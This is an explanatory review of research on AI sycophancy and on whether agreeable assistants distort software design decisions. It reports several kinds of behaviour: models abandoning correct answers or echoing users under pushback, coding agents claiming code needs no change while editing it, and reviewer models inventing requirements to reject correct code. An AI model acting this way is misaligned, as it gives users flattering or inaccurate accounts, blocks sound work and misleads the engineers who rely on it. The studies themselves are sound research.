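In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a loosely defined planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate and others used dialectical inquiry, in which people debate a plan against a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans.

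Objections can also be biased. Practitioners who attended the 2025 workshop raised slightly more biased counterarguments than their untrained colleagues, and Borowa and colleagues suggest that teachers limit people to a few important counterarguments. Criticism may also lead people to hide problems. One of the architects interviewed about technical debt had tried to list it, but employees and managers were ashamed of past mistakes, feared the consequences and did not want to say what they were responsible for.

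Outside the laboratory, the benefits are less clear. De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis (2003) found that teams reporting more conflict about their work tended to perform worse. De Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012) combined 116 studies and found almost no average relationship between conflict about the work and performance, with better results where such conflict did not come with personal friction. These are correlations, and a failing project gives people more to argue about. The studies also measure conflict in general, whereas the hidden-profile experiments tested differences of opinion before a single decision. *Dissent as a facilitator* (Schulz-Hardt, Mojzisch and Vogelgesang, 2009) concludes that minority dissent is especially useful for creativity and performance, but that researchers do not yet fully understand how organisations can best use it.

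### The colleagues engineers actually have

Colleagues often don't disagree, or don't say so when they do, although the worry about models assumes that they would. In the pilot for the 2025 experiment, the researchers let each pair discuss the system, and one participant held back opinions because the other, a superior, dominated the conversation. The researchers then separated the pairs for the main experiment. In the earlier pilot with two student teams, Borowa observed that members rarely pointed out faults in a proposal and that both teams had a strong need to reassure themselves that they were on the right course.

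The interviews on technical debt describe two kinds of workplace in which nobody challenges bad ideas. In very relaxed companies, often start-ups, ambitious young engineers make important decisions alone. In authoritarian ones, junior staff have little say and nobody corrects their superiors' mistakes. Borowa and colleagues also found that overconfident architects decided quickly and that quieter team members followed them. One engineer wrote an enormous set of deployment scripts without consulting anyone, and nobody else could understand them. Consulting a language model might have prompted the engineer to consider who else would need to read them.

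Colleagues can also make a decision harder to revisit by having shared in it. A practitioner in the 2025 experiment refused to consider microservices or any other structure for one component, saying that they and a colleague had already defined the system that way. Fashion also affects whole teams. In interviews about what drives their decisions, practitioners told Borowa of "resume driven development", choosing technologies that will look good on a CV. If all five engineers want microservices for that reason, their meeting resembles the groups that began in agreement and hardly ever found the best candidate, and replacing it with an agreeable model would lose little.

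Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist that a majority's power depends on unanimity, and that one challenger frees others to speak even if the challenger is wrong. The loss of dissent is therefore greatest in teams where at least one person sees the problem differently and is willing to say so. Less experienced engineers may not realise that they work in such a team. In Borowa's questionnaire, beginners, unlike experienced practitioners, tended to believe that their colleagues weighed the same considerations as they did.

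### From hiring cases to system design

Researchers build a correct answer into a hidden profile, but a system design does not have one. Designers also have to think of the options themselves, while the groups in these experiments chose from a fixed list. The participants were often strangers who met for a single session, so they did not have to keep working with someone they had contradicted, as engineers do. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how much dissent would help a software team.

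The mechanism is more likely than the percentages to carry over to software design. Engineers know different things about a system, and an architecture can fail because of a fact that only one of them knew. Design groups also have the same reasons to repeat what everyone already knows. Dissent might help even more in design, since it can introduce an option the group had not considered. Nemeth and colleagues found some support for this in the United States and France, where groups encouraged to debate and criticise ideas generally came up with more of them than groups under the usual brainstorming rule against criticism.

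Direct evidence from software is thinner. In *Improving Software Design Reasoning* (2018), Tang, Bex and colleagues gave six of 12 student teams and two of five professional teams cards that reminded them to examine their reasoning. Teams with the cards reasoned more, and the more a team discussed its reasoning, the more justifications it found for its design. *Expertise in professional software design* (1998) compared 12 high-performing designers with 12 moderate performers and found that the high performers more often described cooperating with colleagues. But the researchers identified the high performers partly through peer nominations, and people may well nominate those who cooperate. Both studies suggest that talking to colleagues helps, but neither varied whether the colleagues disagreed.

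## Tests of whether models side with the engineer

Deference is easier to measure in a model than in a colleague, because researchers can ask a model the same question thousands of times and change only the user's stated opinion. A colleague would remember the last conversation. Researchers have run such tests on trivia, moral dilemmas, logic puzzles and code. No published study appears to have tested an architecture decision this way, so the evidence about design is indirect.

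### How training may produce agreement

Developers train a model in stages. In pre-training it learns to predict text, and in instruction tuning it learns to imitate example answers to requests. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred kind. In most explanations, sycophancy comes from this last stage, because raters often prefer a well-written sycophantic answer.

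*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation on three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. Three tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, echoed the user's opinions, or flattered a user who wanted personal advice. After instruction tuning, each model's score on every test was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

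The kinds of agreement also developed differently. By the end of instruction tuning, all three models echoed opinions more than they had after pre-training, but abandoned correct answers less. In SmolLM3, extra training between the two stages cut the rate of abandoning correct answers from 66% to 24.5%, but instruction tuning raised it to 53%. In OLMo 3, the largest rise in echoing opinions came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers a program can check.

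These results weaken the usual explanation without ruling it out. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the instruction-tuning examples, so those examples may have passed on the raters' preference for agreement. When the researchers used the models' internal activity to score the training data for sycophancy, the preferred answers also scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families. The models studied have only three to eight billion parameters, and a similar study of the leading models would need intermediate versions that their developers do not publish. Still, a developer who corrects only the raters' bias may leave much of the problem in place.

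### What a flip rate hides

The flip rate, the share of answers a model changes after the user objects, counts both corrected mistakes and abandoned correct answers. If one model corrects 30 mistakes in 100 answers and another abandons 30 correct answers in 100, both have a flip rate of 30%. Models also change some answers simply because someone asks again, without objecting.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, designed a test that separates these cases. They replayed a question and the model's earlier answer, added one line of pushback, and asked for the answer again. A control replay was identical except that it lacked the line of pushback. The effect of the pushback is then a difference:

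effect = share of answers changed with the pushback − share changed without it

The test covered eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and used 240 short moral dilemmas. Some pushback stated the opposite opinion, and some disputed the answer without offering an alternative. When ten of the models were ranked by how readily they gave way to each kind, the two rankings had a correlation of about zero. GPT-5 mini changed 38 percentage points more of its answers when the user stated a fairly confident opinion, but only 5 points more after a mild objection. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22. Which assistant gives way more easily could therefore depend on whether an engineer says "I'd split it up" or "I'm not sure that's right."

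The effect also depended on how consistently the model answered. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 26 points on average, but by 92 points on the ten dilemmas where its repeated answers had been divided. Claude Opus 5 did not move even on dilemmas of that kind. Experienced engineers disagree about when to adopt microservices, so a model's answers may well be divided too. If so, a score averaged over easier questions would understate how readily the model changes its answer.

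Huang and Zhang also tested six of the models on arithmetic, where they could tell whether a model that changed its answer was correcting an error or giving in to the user. Under most kinds of pushback, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out the calculation again in 70% to 91% of its replies, compared with 15% in the control. The great majority of those recalculations ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work. When the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones.

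### Which claims models concede

In a separate experiment, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues varied how hard the user's claim was to check (*Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, 2026). They gave 200 questions to eight models with reasoning modes switched off. The user first asked a neutral question, then pushed a wrong answer or a chosen position three times. The researchers counted how often the model endorsed the user's claim by the end, excluding conversations where it already did so at the start.

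| What the user pushed | Conversations in which the model gave way |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a factual question | 1.3% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that one clue refutes | 6.4% |
| A wrong answer to a logic puzzle that takes 4 to 16 clues to refute | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a disputed public policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice about wellbeing | 77.0% |

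The kind of claim explained far more of the variation than the choice of model did, and the style of argument explained almost none. Simple repetition led the model to concede in 15.0% of conversations, slightly more often than bad arguments (12.9%) or emotional appeals (13.2%). Of the concessions that lasted to the end of the conversation, 84% began after the first push.

On the hardest puzzles, most concessions came from models that did not know the answer. Models gave way in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not solve, but in only 3.5% of those about puzzles they solved reliably. This is more like a junior engineer deferring to someone who sounds certain than a flatterer hiding an opinion. More thinking time eliminated concessions on the hardest puzzles in the two models retested at maximum reasoning, from 19.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 12.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

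Reasoning helped less with personal choices, which have no answer to work out. Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed 44% of them without reasoning and 25% with it, while GPT-5.6 Luna stayed at about 90%. Among the eight models with reasoning off, the rate ranged from 39% for Grok 4.3 to over 99% for Gemini 3 Flash. Endorsing a personal choice is not necessarily an error, since the user may know best what suits them. The rates measure how often models endorse users' choices, but not how many of those choices were bad.

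Wording can still matter when it changes who the opinion is attributed to. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 publicly downloadable models. They attached a right or wrong opinion to each question in 21 ways. The models averaged about 57% accuracy with no opinion attached. Accuracy fell to 28% when the prompt introduced a wrong opinion with "we think" and then asked what "we" think the answer is. The next most damaging version attributed the wrong answer to an expert and left accuracy at about 41%. Whether users called themselves experts or novices made almost no difference.

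The "we" result may exaggerate the models' deference. A model asked what "we" think might reasonably report the opinion it has just read, and Seo and colleagues acknowledge that this version may change the task. The models also had to answer in a word or phrase, without reasoning. The finding is still relevant to software teams, because engineers often write "we're planning to split the ordering system" when only one of them has decided.

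### Biased questions about the design of code

The tests closest to architecture concern small questions of code design. Fahad, Asif and Tawhid (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts*, looked at four code smells, or signs of poor structure in a program: a class that does too much (a "blob"), a class that only stores data, a method that is too long, and a method that relies mostly on another class ("feature envy"). Feature envy resembles a small architectural mistake, since it puts behaviour in the wrong part of the system.

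Researchers gave two models 175 pieces of code for each code smell and asked how severe the smell was, from "none" to "critical". They then repeated the request for the same code with a misleading introduction. In one version the user was completely confident that the code was clean, in another the code supposedly followed accepted design principles, and in the third an automated tool had supposedly found nothing wrong.

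The first of their two measures, the decision flip rate, is the share of verdicts that changed, and it ranged from 38% to almost 73%. The second, the false alignment rate, is defined as the share of biased prompts on which the model wrongly agreed with the user. The published rates of 79% to 100% make sense only if they also count correct agreements, because most of the code was clean and a model that always agreed with the user would usually have been right.

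Most of the changes behind the most striking flip rate were corrections. Qwen 2.5 Coder changed its verdict on 127 of the 175 samples that it checked for feature envy, and under the biased prompts it rated all 175 as clean. The data set contained only 42 samples with that smell, so at least 85 of the 127 changes, or two thirds, moved to the correct answer. The biased prompts stopped the false alarms that the model had raised under the neutral prompt, but they also made it miss every real case.

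Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to today's assistants. The models, Qwen 2.5 Coder and Llama 3.1, date from 2024 and have only seven and eight billion parameters. All three biased prompts told the model to answer "none", so the results combine deference to a belief with obedience to an instruction. Such prompts resemble an engineer asking an assistant to "just confirm" a plan, rather than merely mentioning a preference.

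Fahad and colleagues then tried a prompt that presented the user's comment as an unverified claim, had the model list specific signs of the smell, and based the verdict on how many it found. The flip rate fell to 12% to 20% for blobs and feature envy and 22% to 27% for long methods. For data classes it was still 41% to 46%, well above the 12% to 26% stated in the article's text. Qwen had found 3% of the blobs when falsely told that an automated check had found no problems. With the new prompt it found 56%, though more than half of its blob warnings were still false. The new prompt no longer presented the demand for "none" as an instruction, which may explain part of the gain.

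### Agents that keep refactoring

An assistant that can edit files can comply with a user without expressing an opinion. Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, using refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does. They used 50 short Java programs that were already clean and ten larger, highly graded student projects. A simulated developer asked a coding agent to refactor each one ten times in a row, but could not say what to change or why.

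The researchers ran five models through two popular agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They expected a capable agent to make at most one useful round of changes and then decline to make more. As expected, complexity and code smells fell sharply after the first request and hardly improved afterwards. But the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of the 3,000 turns.

| Model | First turn without an edit, short programs | First turn without an edit, student projects | Code changed up to that point, short programs |
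|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.2 | about 7 | 9.4 times the original size |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 5 | 6.6 | 8.2 times |
| GPT-5.5 | near 10 | near 10 | 9.5 times |
| GPT-5.4 mini | near 10 | near 10 | 20.5 times |
| GPT-5.4 | near 10 | near 10 | 31.0 times |

The last column adds up every line an agent added, deleted or edited, so a line it rewrote five times counts five times. On the student projects, which were much longer, the totals ranged from 0.47 times the original size for Opus 4.8 to 0.88 times for GPT-5.4.

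Opus 4.8 refused early on the short programs, but when the requests continued, it changed another 6.7 times the original amount of code. Over all ten turns it changed about 16 times the original amount, compared with roughly 10 times for both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. An engineer who made only three or four requests would have thought Opus the most restrained of the five models.

Jiang and colleagues also report that agents often said code needed no more changes and edited it in the same turn. On the student projects, Opus 4.8 did so in 72% of the turns with such a statement. This figure is less reliable than the others because the researchers found the statements by searching for key phrases, and they tuned the search by treating a match as a mistake whenever the agent had edited the code. This method cannot distinguish a real contradiction from a misread phrase. The GPT models had lower rates,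 between 4% and 16% on the short programs, but this does not show that they were more consistent, because they seldom stopped at all.

The direction of the changes matters most for design. Every model split code into new methods and classes far more often than it merged them. On the student projects, GPT-5.5 made an average of 22.6 such splits and 0.1 merges. Later turns also increased coupling, the degree to which parts of a program depend on one another. If the same pattern holds for architecture, an engineer who keeps asking whether the ordering system could be "cleaner" may end up with more and more services, even if they never said they favour microservices.

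The researchers acknowledge that the simulated developer was a deliberate worst case, and few people ask ten times for improvements they cannot specify. Some obedience is also reasonable, since the user owns the code and did ask for changes. But the behaviour persisted when the simulated developer gave concrete directions in the style of experienced programmers, and when the agents worked on large open-source projects. More reasoning did not prevent it either, and GPT-5.5 undid and redid more of its own work at higher effort settings. On logic puzzles, extra reasoning let models discover that the user was wrong, but those puzzles have a final answer and refactoring does not.

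### Reviewers that reject correct code

Several models often reject correct work, which they would rarely do if they simply told users what they wanted to hear. GPT-4o became much harsher on two sets of programs when it also had to explain its verdict and propose a fix. On the larger set, Jin and Chen found that this longer prompt raised its false rejections from 184 to 451 and cut the number of faulty programs it accepted from 19 to almost none.

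The size of the effect varied across other models, and sometimes its direction did too. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, rejected 58% of the correct programs in the larger set when it gave only a verdict, and 62% with the longest prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash became only slightly stricter. Mistral Small 3.1 rejected fewer correct programs on all three sets when it had to explain its verdict, then more when it also had to supply a fix.

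The models' reasons resembled those of an overzealous human reviewer. In 14% of the mistaken rejections, the model had added a requirement that was not in the task, and in 12% it had misread an actual requirement. The models rarely objected to style or speed. Invented requirements are even more likely in architecture than in a short function, because nobody writes down everything that a system need not do. For example, a model might reject the single ordering program because it could not serve ten million customers, even though the shop has 20,000.

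The same model can make both errors on the same code, as Qwen did. The wording of the request largely determined Qwen's verdict. A model may confirm a design or report faults in it because the engineer asked it to, whether or not the design has any faults.

### Missing context and inconsistent advice

In *LLMs as Assistants in Software Architecture Design*, published in *IEEE Software*, Cervantes, Cai and Kazman (2026) compared models' design decisions with those of practising architects on several problems. The models suggested relevant options, but the architects often disagreed with the suggestions or distrusted them. The main complaints were that the models lacked context and were inconsistent, not that they sided with the engineer. The researchers still consider models valuable for generating options and as a sounding board, provided that people make the final decisions.

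These faults require different precautions than sycophancy does. A model that hasn't been told about the shop's unreliable network will recommend the wrong structure even to an engineer with no preference. Inconsistency is easy to mistake for deference, because an engineer who objects and gets a different answer may think the objection caused the change, when the model might have changed its answer anyway. Huang and Zhang therefore subtracted the changes that occurred without pushback.

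Other studies point to the same weaknesses. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026), models checked whether projects had followed their own recorded decisions, and missing or unstated context accounted for 28% of the wrong verdicts. Often the model lacked the configuration files or could not tell which version of a component was in use. *Hierarchical Evaluation of Software Design Capabilities of Large Language Models of Code* (Saad, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could recognise coupling between parts of a program and cohesion, which is how well the contents of one part belong together. With guidance, the models judged cohesion well even when the code contained distracting material. Their scores on coupling, which is central to deciding whether to split up a monolith, fell by more than half when the code contained such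 material and the task was open-ended.

The form of a request can change a design even when the request doesn't reveal the engineer's preference. *Towards a Characterization of Microservice Architectures Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to turn descriptions of two monoliths into microservices. Including worked examples in the prompt affected the structure more than the choice of company did. The study did not judge which designs were better, so it shows that the models were sensitive to the prompt, but not that they made errors.

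A more structured process seems to help. In *Better Together*, Cervantes, Kazman and Cai led a model through Attribute-Driven Design, an established method that starts from the quality attributes a system must have. The resulting architectures met their main requirements and had thorough documentation, but the researchers still thought people needed to guide the most critical and nuanced decisions.

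Jin and Chen point to earlier research suggesting that models used as judges can favour answers that resemble their own over answers that do the task better. If the same happens with architecture, an engineer who asks a model to compare the model's proposal with a colleague's may not get a fair comparison. The same bias could also look like agreement with the engineer if the model drafted the engineer's plan in an earlier conversation.

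### From checkable code to architecture

Architecture decisions involve several of the kinds of claim that Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested. Models will probably hold firm on whether a single database transaction can cover both the order and the stock reservation, which is a technical fact. Working out whether a failed payment could leave stock reserved forever is more like solving a long logic puzzle, because the answer depends on how several services behave together. A model with the code and enough time to reason might solve it, but without them it might defer to a confident engineer. Whether a team of five should accept more night-time alarms in exchange for faster releases depends partly on priorities, so it is closer to a personal choice.

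These cases differ enough to affect how much a model's approval should raise an engineer's confidence. Suppose a model judges designs as well as the peer in the earlier calculation, except that the engineer's preference leads it to endorse some plans it would otherwise have rejected. If it endorses 1.3% of those plans, the share for plain facts, its approval raises the engineer's confidence from 60% to 81%. At 29.7%, the share for the hard puzzles, confidence rises to 73%, and at 77%, the share for personal choices, it rises to only 64%. The true share for architecture could lie anywhere in this range, and it probably varies within a single conversation.

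Models may defer to engineers less than the highest figure suggests. The personal choices in the experiment concerned the user's own wellbeing, where good advice includes respecting the user's wishes. A design also affects colleagues and customers, and much of the argument about it rests on facts that a model can check. The users in the experiment also pushed three times, whereas an engineer may mention a preference only once. But a model that lacks facts about the system cannot verify the engineer's claims however long it reasons, and no failing test will reveal that the architecture is wrong.

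It is also harder to tell whether a model's change of mind is sycophantic in architecture than in arithmetic, where the user's confidence has no bearing on the answer. An engineer who leans towards microservices may have reasons that are missing from the prompt, such as a release that went badly last month. A model that takes the preference as weak evidence of such reasons is not necessarily flattering the engineer. The engineer's confidence may have some bearing on which design is right, but nobody has measured how much.

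A direct test would need to control for this. Researchers could give the model a full account of a system, including its traffic, staff, budget and past failures, and state that the engineer knows nothing more. They would then ask for a recommendation with no stated preference, with a preference for splitting the system, and with a preference for keeping it whole, repeating each version many times to measure how much the model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same. If experienced architects judged the cases beforehand, the results would also show whether a stated preference distorted the advice more where the evidence clearly favoured one design or where the architects disagreed. Fahad and colleagues list assessing design quality among the tasks on which researchers should test sycophancy next.

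## Experiments on people who consult an agreeing assistant

A model's deference matters only if it changes what people believe or do. Several experiments have tested whether it does by giving some people a more agreeable assistant than others and comparing the results. None involved software architects, and the closest had students repair faulty programs.

### Debugging with an assistant that rarely corrects

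In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to improve two short programs, one predicting whether a person had a high income and the other predicting wine quality. The researchers had planted four conceptual mistakes in each program. In the income data, for example, low earners outnumbered high earners ten to one, so a program could look accurate overall and still miss most of the high earners.

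Every student used a highly sycophantic assistant for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. Both assistants ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. A separate copy of the model, which had the solutions, read each message and listed the student's likely misconceptions for the assistant. The highly sycophantic assistant had instructions to support the student's beliefs, right or wrong. The other had no such instructions and usually corrected the listed misconceptions.

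The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes with the assistant. The researchers scored the result on a scale where 0% was the original program and 100% was a version with every fix. Students averaged 49.3% with the less sycophantic assistant and 4.8% with the sycophantic one, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. The scores varied widely, and some students made the program worse.

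The students also rated their confidence in 12 statements about the program before and after each session. Their mistaken beliefs became more accurate after they used the less sycophantic assistant, but not after they used the sycophantic one. Neither assistant had much effect on beliefs that were already correct. The number of correct beliefs after the session did not differ significantly between the assistants, so the corrections mainly changed how sure the students were.

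Students brought misconceptions to both assistants at similar rates and followed their advice about equally often. But unhelpful reliance, such as applying a fix for a problem the program didn't have, made up 47.4% of interactions with the sycophantic assistant and 3% of those with the other. One student asked a mistaken question, received irrelevant code and spent several turns trying to make it run. The student later described something close to cognitive surrender, saying "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

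Correction did not always work either. The less sycophantic assistant correctly told one student that the program had learned its training examples too closely. The student ignored the suggested fix and later rated the assistant unreliable because it had insisted on the point.

Most students did not realise that one assistant was more agreeable. When the researchers asked about differences, seven of the 24 described something related to agreement, five mentioned other things such as formatting or tone, and 12 had noticed none. The students rated the two assistants about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, but they thought the less sycophantic one had offered more alternatives and improved their program more. They had therefore noticed some of the effects without identifying the cause. Some blamed their own questions, and an engineer whose plan went wrong might likewise blame their own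 prompt.

The difference in scores probably exaggerates the harm that ordinary sycophancy does. The less sycophantic assistant worked from a list of misconceptions drawn up by a model that knew the answers, and no assistant has such a list for an architecture. No students worked without an assistant, so the experiment can't show that a sycophantic one is worse than none. The researchers also encouraged students to state their theories when asking for help. In pilot sessions, people who asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code" revealed little about their beliefs, and the two assistants behaved similarly. An engineer who asks what could go wrong with a plan before saying who favours it may likewise be somewhat protected from sycophancy.

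### How confidence can grow without progress

People can become more certain of a wrong idea even if they reason perfectly about the evidence they receive. Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths of Princeton University show this mathematically in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. The user in their model assumes that the assistant's examples are a fair sample of the world, but the assistant produces examples that would be typical if the user's stated belief were true.

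Suppose 100 engineers want to know why releases are slow. Each thinks the program's size and slow tests are equally likely to be the cause. Half of them name the program's size to the assistant and half name the tests. The tests are the real cause, and each piece of evidence points to the real cause 80% of the time.

If the assistant reports evidence from the actual system, 80 of the engineers will see evidence pointing to the tests and 20 will see evidence pointing to the program's size. By Bayes' rule, each becomes 80% confident in the cause their evidence favours, so 80 engineers now lean towards the right answer.

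A sycophantic assistant instead supplies evidence as if the cause the engineer named were the real one. Of the 50 who named the program's size, 40 see evidence for size and 10 see evidence for the tests. For the other 50, the numbers are reversed. Everyone is again 80% confident, but 50 engineers still favour each cause, so the group has become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Batista and Griffiths prove the general result. Write p(h | d₀) for the user's belief in a hypothesis h after seeing some initial data d₀. The user states one hypothesis, h\*, and the assistant replies with new data d₁ that it draws from p(d | h\*), the data one would expect if h\* were true. Averaged over the hypotheses that users might state and the replies they might get,

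average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The average belief therefore stays where it was, but further examples based on the same stated belief make an individual more and more certain of it. About half of the engineers who wrongly named the program's size would see three pieces of evidence for it in a row, which would make them over 98% confident. With evidence from the actual system, fewer than 1% of them would become that confident in the wrong size. A mistaken assumption about where the examples come from is enough to cause this, even in a user without confirmation bias.

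To test the prediction, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They recruited 557 people online, who worked with an assistant running on GPT-5.1. The task went as follows:

1. The participant sees the numbers 2-4-6 and learns that they obey a hidden rule.
2. The participant guesses the rule and rates the chance of being right from 0 to 100.
3. The assistant presents another sequence, and the participant guesses and gives a rating again.
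4. The assistant presents one more sequence, and the participant gives a final guess and rating.

The hidden rule was that all three numbers are even. Many people who see 2-4-6 guess a narrower rule, such as "the numbers go up by two". If the next sequence is 8-10-12, the guess seems confirmed, but that sequence fits both rules. The sequence 2-8-14 fits only the hidden rule, so it shows that the guess is wrong.

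| How the assistant chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers, ignoring the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Without instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

GPT-5.1 with no instructions about confirming guesses had about the same effect as an assistant told to confirm every guess. Participants who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often. Most of them still failed, but their confidence fell sharply, so they knew they hadn't found the answer. A fifth group used an assistant told to praise the participant's thinking, and 11.8% of them found the rule. Flattery therefore seems less important here than the choice of examples.

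The results on confidence are stronger than those on discovery. The difference in discovery between contradicting and confirming sequences could easily be due to chance. Random sequences also led more people to quit, with 16% of that group never giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the assistant confirmed. If the people who quit were the most confused, the success rate among those who stayed is somewhat too high. The task took about five minutes and paid $1.10, so participants had little reason to persist.

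The puzzle also suits the theory unusually well because the typical first guess is a special case of the true rule. Something similar can happen in architecture. An engineer who believes that microservices speed up releases might ask for examples and receive five real success stories. Those stories would equally fit the broader explanation that well-staffed teams with good automated tests release quickly under any structure. To tell the two apart, the engineer would need to hear about a company that split its system and slowed down, or one that sped up without splitting anything.

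### Certainty and trust in personal conflicts

The largest effects on people's certainty come from research on personal conflicts, not engineering. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) describes three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from Reddit, where other users had judged the person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what the person had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with an assistant that either endorsed or criticised their actions.

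After the live conversations, people whose assistant had endorsed their behaviour rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" than those whose assistant had criticised it, and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined dilemmas, where people felt 43% to 62% more in the right and were 21% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those whose behaviour had been criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose behaviour had been endorsed.

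People also preferred the adviser that endorsed them. They rated its answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more, and were about 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions.

In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its agreement influenced them just as much. Whether the tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference to their judgements either. Agreement had more influence on people who considered the adviser objective, which might matter for engineers if they regard a model as a neutral source of technical knowledge.

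These experiments compare approval with disapproval, so they don't show how much of the difference each caused. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. The subject matter also limits how far the results apply to design. In a quarrel, the adviser hears one side and can check almost nothing, and the user's self-respect is at stake. An engineer may also be proud of a plan, but can test parts of it.

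One finding does plausibly apply to software. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or address that person's point of view. An assistant that endorses the microservices plan might likewise fail to mention the people who would have to keep a dozen services running at night.

### Comparison with no assistant at all

The strongest evidence against the worry comes from an experiment in which some decisions involved no assistant. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much tax someone owed and how much paid work to take on. For each one, participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked for about three minutes to an assistant running on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. The suggested opening message stated the participant's leaning,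 much as the engineer with the ordering system mentions favouring a split.

With ordinary instructions, the assistant was sycophantic, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Even so, people moved away from their initial leanings. Those who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone. On tasks with a correct answer, their errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom predicted that a sycophantic assistant would push people further apart.

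A likely explanation is that someone who already favors an option has thought of the main reasons for it. Five more supporting arguments may add little, while one objection the person had overlooked may change the decision.

When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the assistant to make participants feel confident in their leaning, the share of considerations supporting that leaning rose to 77%, and the movement away from initial leanings almost vanished. This sycophantic version raised people's certainty more than the ordinary assistant did, but seemed to reduce their errors less. It did not leave people significantly further apart than deciding alone did.

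The participants had just seen these problems for the first time, so they could easily learn something new in a three-minute conversation. An engineer who has argued for microservices for a year has probably heard the standard objections, and would gain less from an assistant that repeated them. The stakes were also small, usually a few dollars or nothing.

Convergence is not always good for a team, either. Groups in the hidden-profile experiments did better when their members began with different preferences. Two engineers with opposing views who consult the same assistant before a design meeting may arrive with less to disagree about. Conlon and Schwardmann studied individuals, so they did not test this.

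### How much agreement people want

The experiments seem to conflict on whether people prefer sycophancy, but they made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared an endorsing assistant with a critical one and found that people preferred the endorsing one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary, already agreeable assistant with an even more agreeable one, which participants rated as less useful and less enjoyable.

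Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4 mini. One had instructions to put accuracy above agreement, one had no special instructions, one had instructions to be mildly sycophantic, and one had instructions to be strongly sycophantic. In the study, 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with the assistant, and another 198 revised two emails using its feedback.

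In the policy discussions, people rated the accuracy-first version lower than the version without special instructions (3.76 versus 4.41 for satisfaction and 3.73 versus 4.26 for trust, on five-point scales). But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the one without special instructions. Together with Conlon and Schwardmann's results, this suggests that current assistants are already about as agreeable as most users want.

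Those ratings are weak evidence of how well the assistants served people. Participants changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of the discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant and 3.6% with the ordinary one, although the evidence for an overall difference between versions was borderline. A model graded the final emails as about equally good whichever version had given feedback, but a complaint about a noisy neighbour leaves less room for improvement than a system design does.

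The accuracy-first instructions may have changed the assistant's manner as well as its opinions, so Naveed and Fain can't say whether people disliked the disagreement or how the assistant expressed it. Either way, an engineer who sets an assistant to be strict may come to trust it less just when it is being more careful.

### The user's own share of the bias

Some of the confirmation would remain even if the assistant were impartial. In *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions*, Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues (2025) report early results from an experiment, which they presented at the International Conference on Information Systems. They looked for confirmation bias in how people treated individual snippets of information and in their overall beliefs. The bias in overall beliefs was strong and persistent, and neither talking to an AI system nor receiving guidance on prompting it changed that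 bias significantly.

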